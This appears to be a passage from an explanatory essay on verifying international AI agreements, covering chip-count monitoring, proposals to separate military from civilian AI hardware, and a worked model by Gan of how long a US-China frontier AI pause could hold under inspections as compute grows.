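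A count of chips does not show what people use them for. Brundage doubts that signals visible from outside can, on their own, distinguish civilian from military computing or permitted from forbidden work. Better software is even harder to detect. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a country whose methods are a year ahead gets three times as much effective compute from the same chips, and neither an accurate chip count nor an overhead image of its data centres would reveal the difference.

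Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, say AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so closely mixed that inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military AI to be recognisably different from civilian AI, for example by using separate hardware. Brundage would make access to new chips depend on passing safety and security audits, and suggests that suppliers might remotely switch off the chips of those who break the rules. His plan relies on good chips being scarce, so it would work less well once many countries could make their own.

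### Why a pause gets harder to verify

The AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence would have the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040, with inspectors counting chips and auditing data centres. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long two rivals could keep such an agreement.

In Gan's main example, one country is six months behind the other. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up rather than six, because about four-fifths of the follower's progress comes from copying and there is less left to copy as the gap closes.

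During the pause, both countries stop improving their AI but continue to add chips, and their compute doubles every six months. A follower that cheats two years into the pause has 16 times as much compute as it had at the start, so it needs only 5.74 months to catch up. The visible gap between the two countries has not changed, but the leader has less than half as long to respond as it would have had at the start.

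Inspectors in the model find a secret programme at an average rate of m per month. The chance that they find it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay if

m ≥ ξ ÷ w,

where w is the time the follower needs to catch up and ξ measures how tempting it is to cheat. With Gan's assumed costs and benefits, ξ is 0.383. Inspections cost money, and neither country will pay for a system that finds cheating in less than about 18 months on average.

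| Months into the pause | Time for a cheating follower to catch up | Average detection time needed to deter cheating | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | No |

The agreement can last until month 18.9. If inspections cost half as much, it can last until month 31.8, and if they cost twice as much, it cannot start. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the start. In that case, no agreement would be possible at the original inspection cost, but one could begin at half that cost.

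These dates are not forecasts, because nobody knows how much the two governments would value an agreement or a lead. The standard for deterrence is also weak. Under the least monitoring that makes cheating unprofitable, a country that cheats anyway has a 68 percent chance of catching up undetected. A nervous government would probably demand a much higher chance of detection.

The direction of the effect is more dependable than the dates. More compute always shortens the catch-up time in Gan's model. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. Slower chip production would make the agreement last longer, and if the two countries agreed to stop adding chips, the catch-up time would not shrink at all. But the model leaves out secret improvements in algorithms during the pause. A follower that found better methods could catch up sooner without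 changing the inspectors' chip count.
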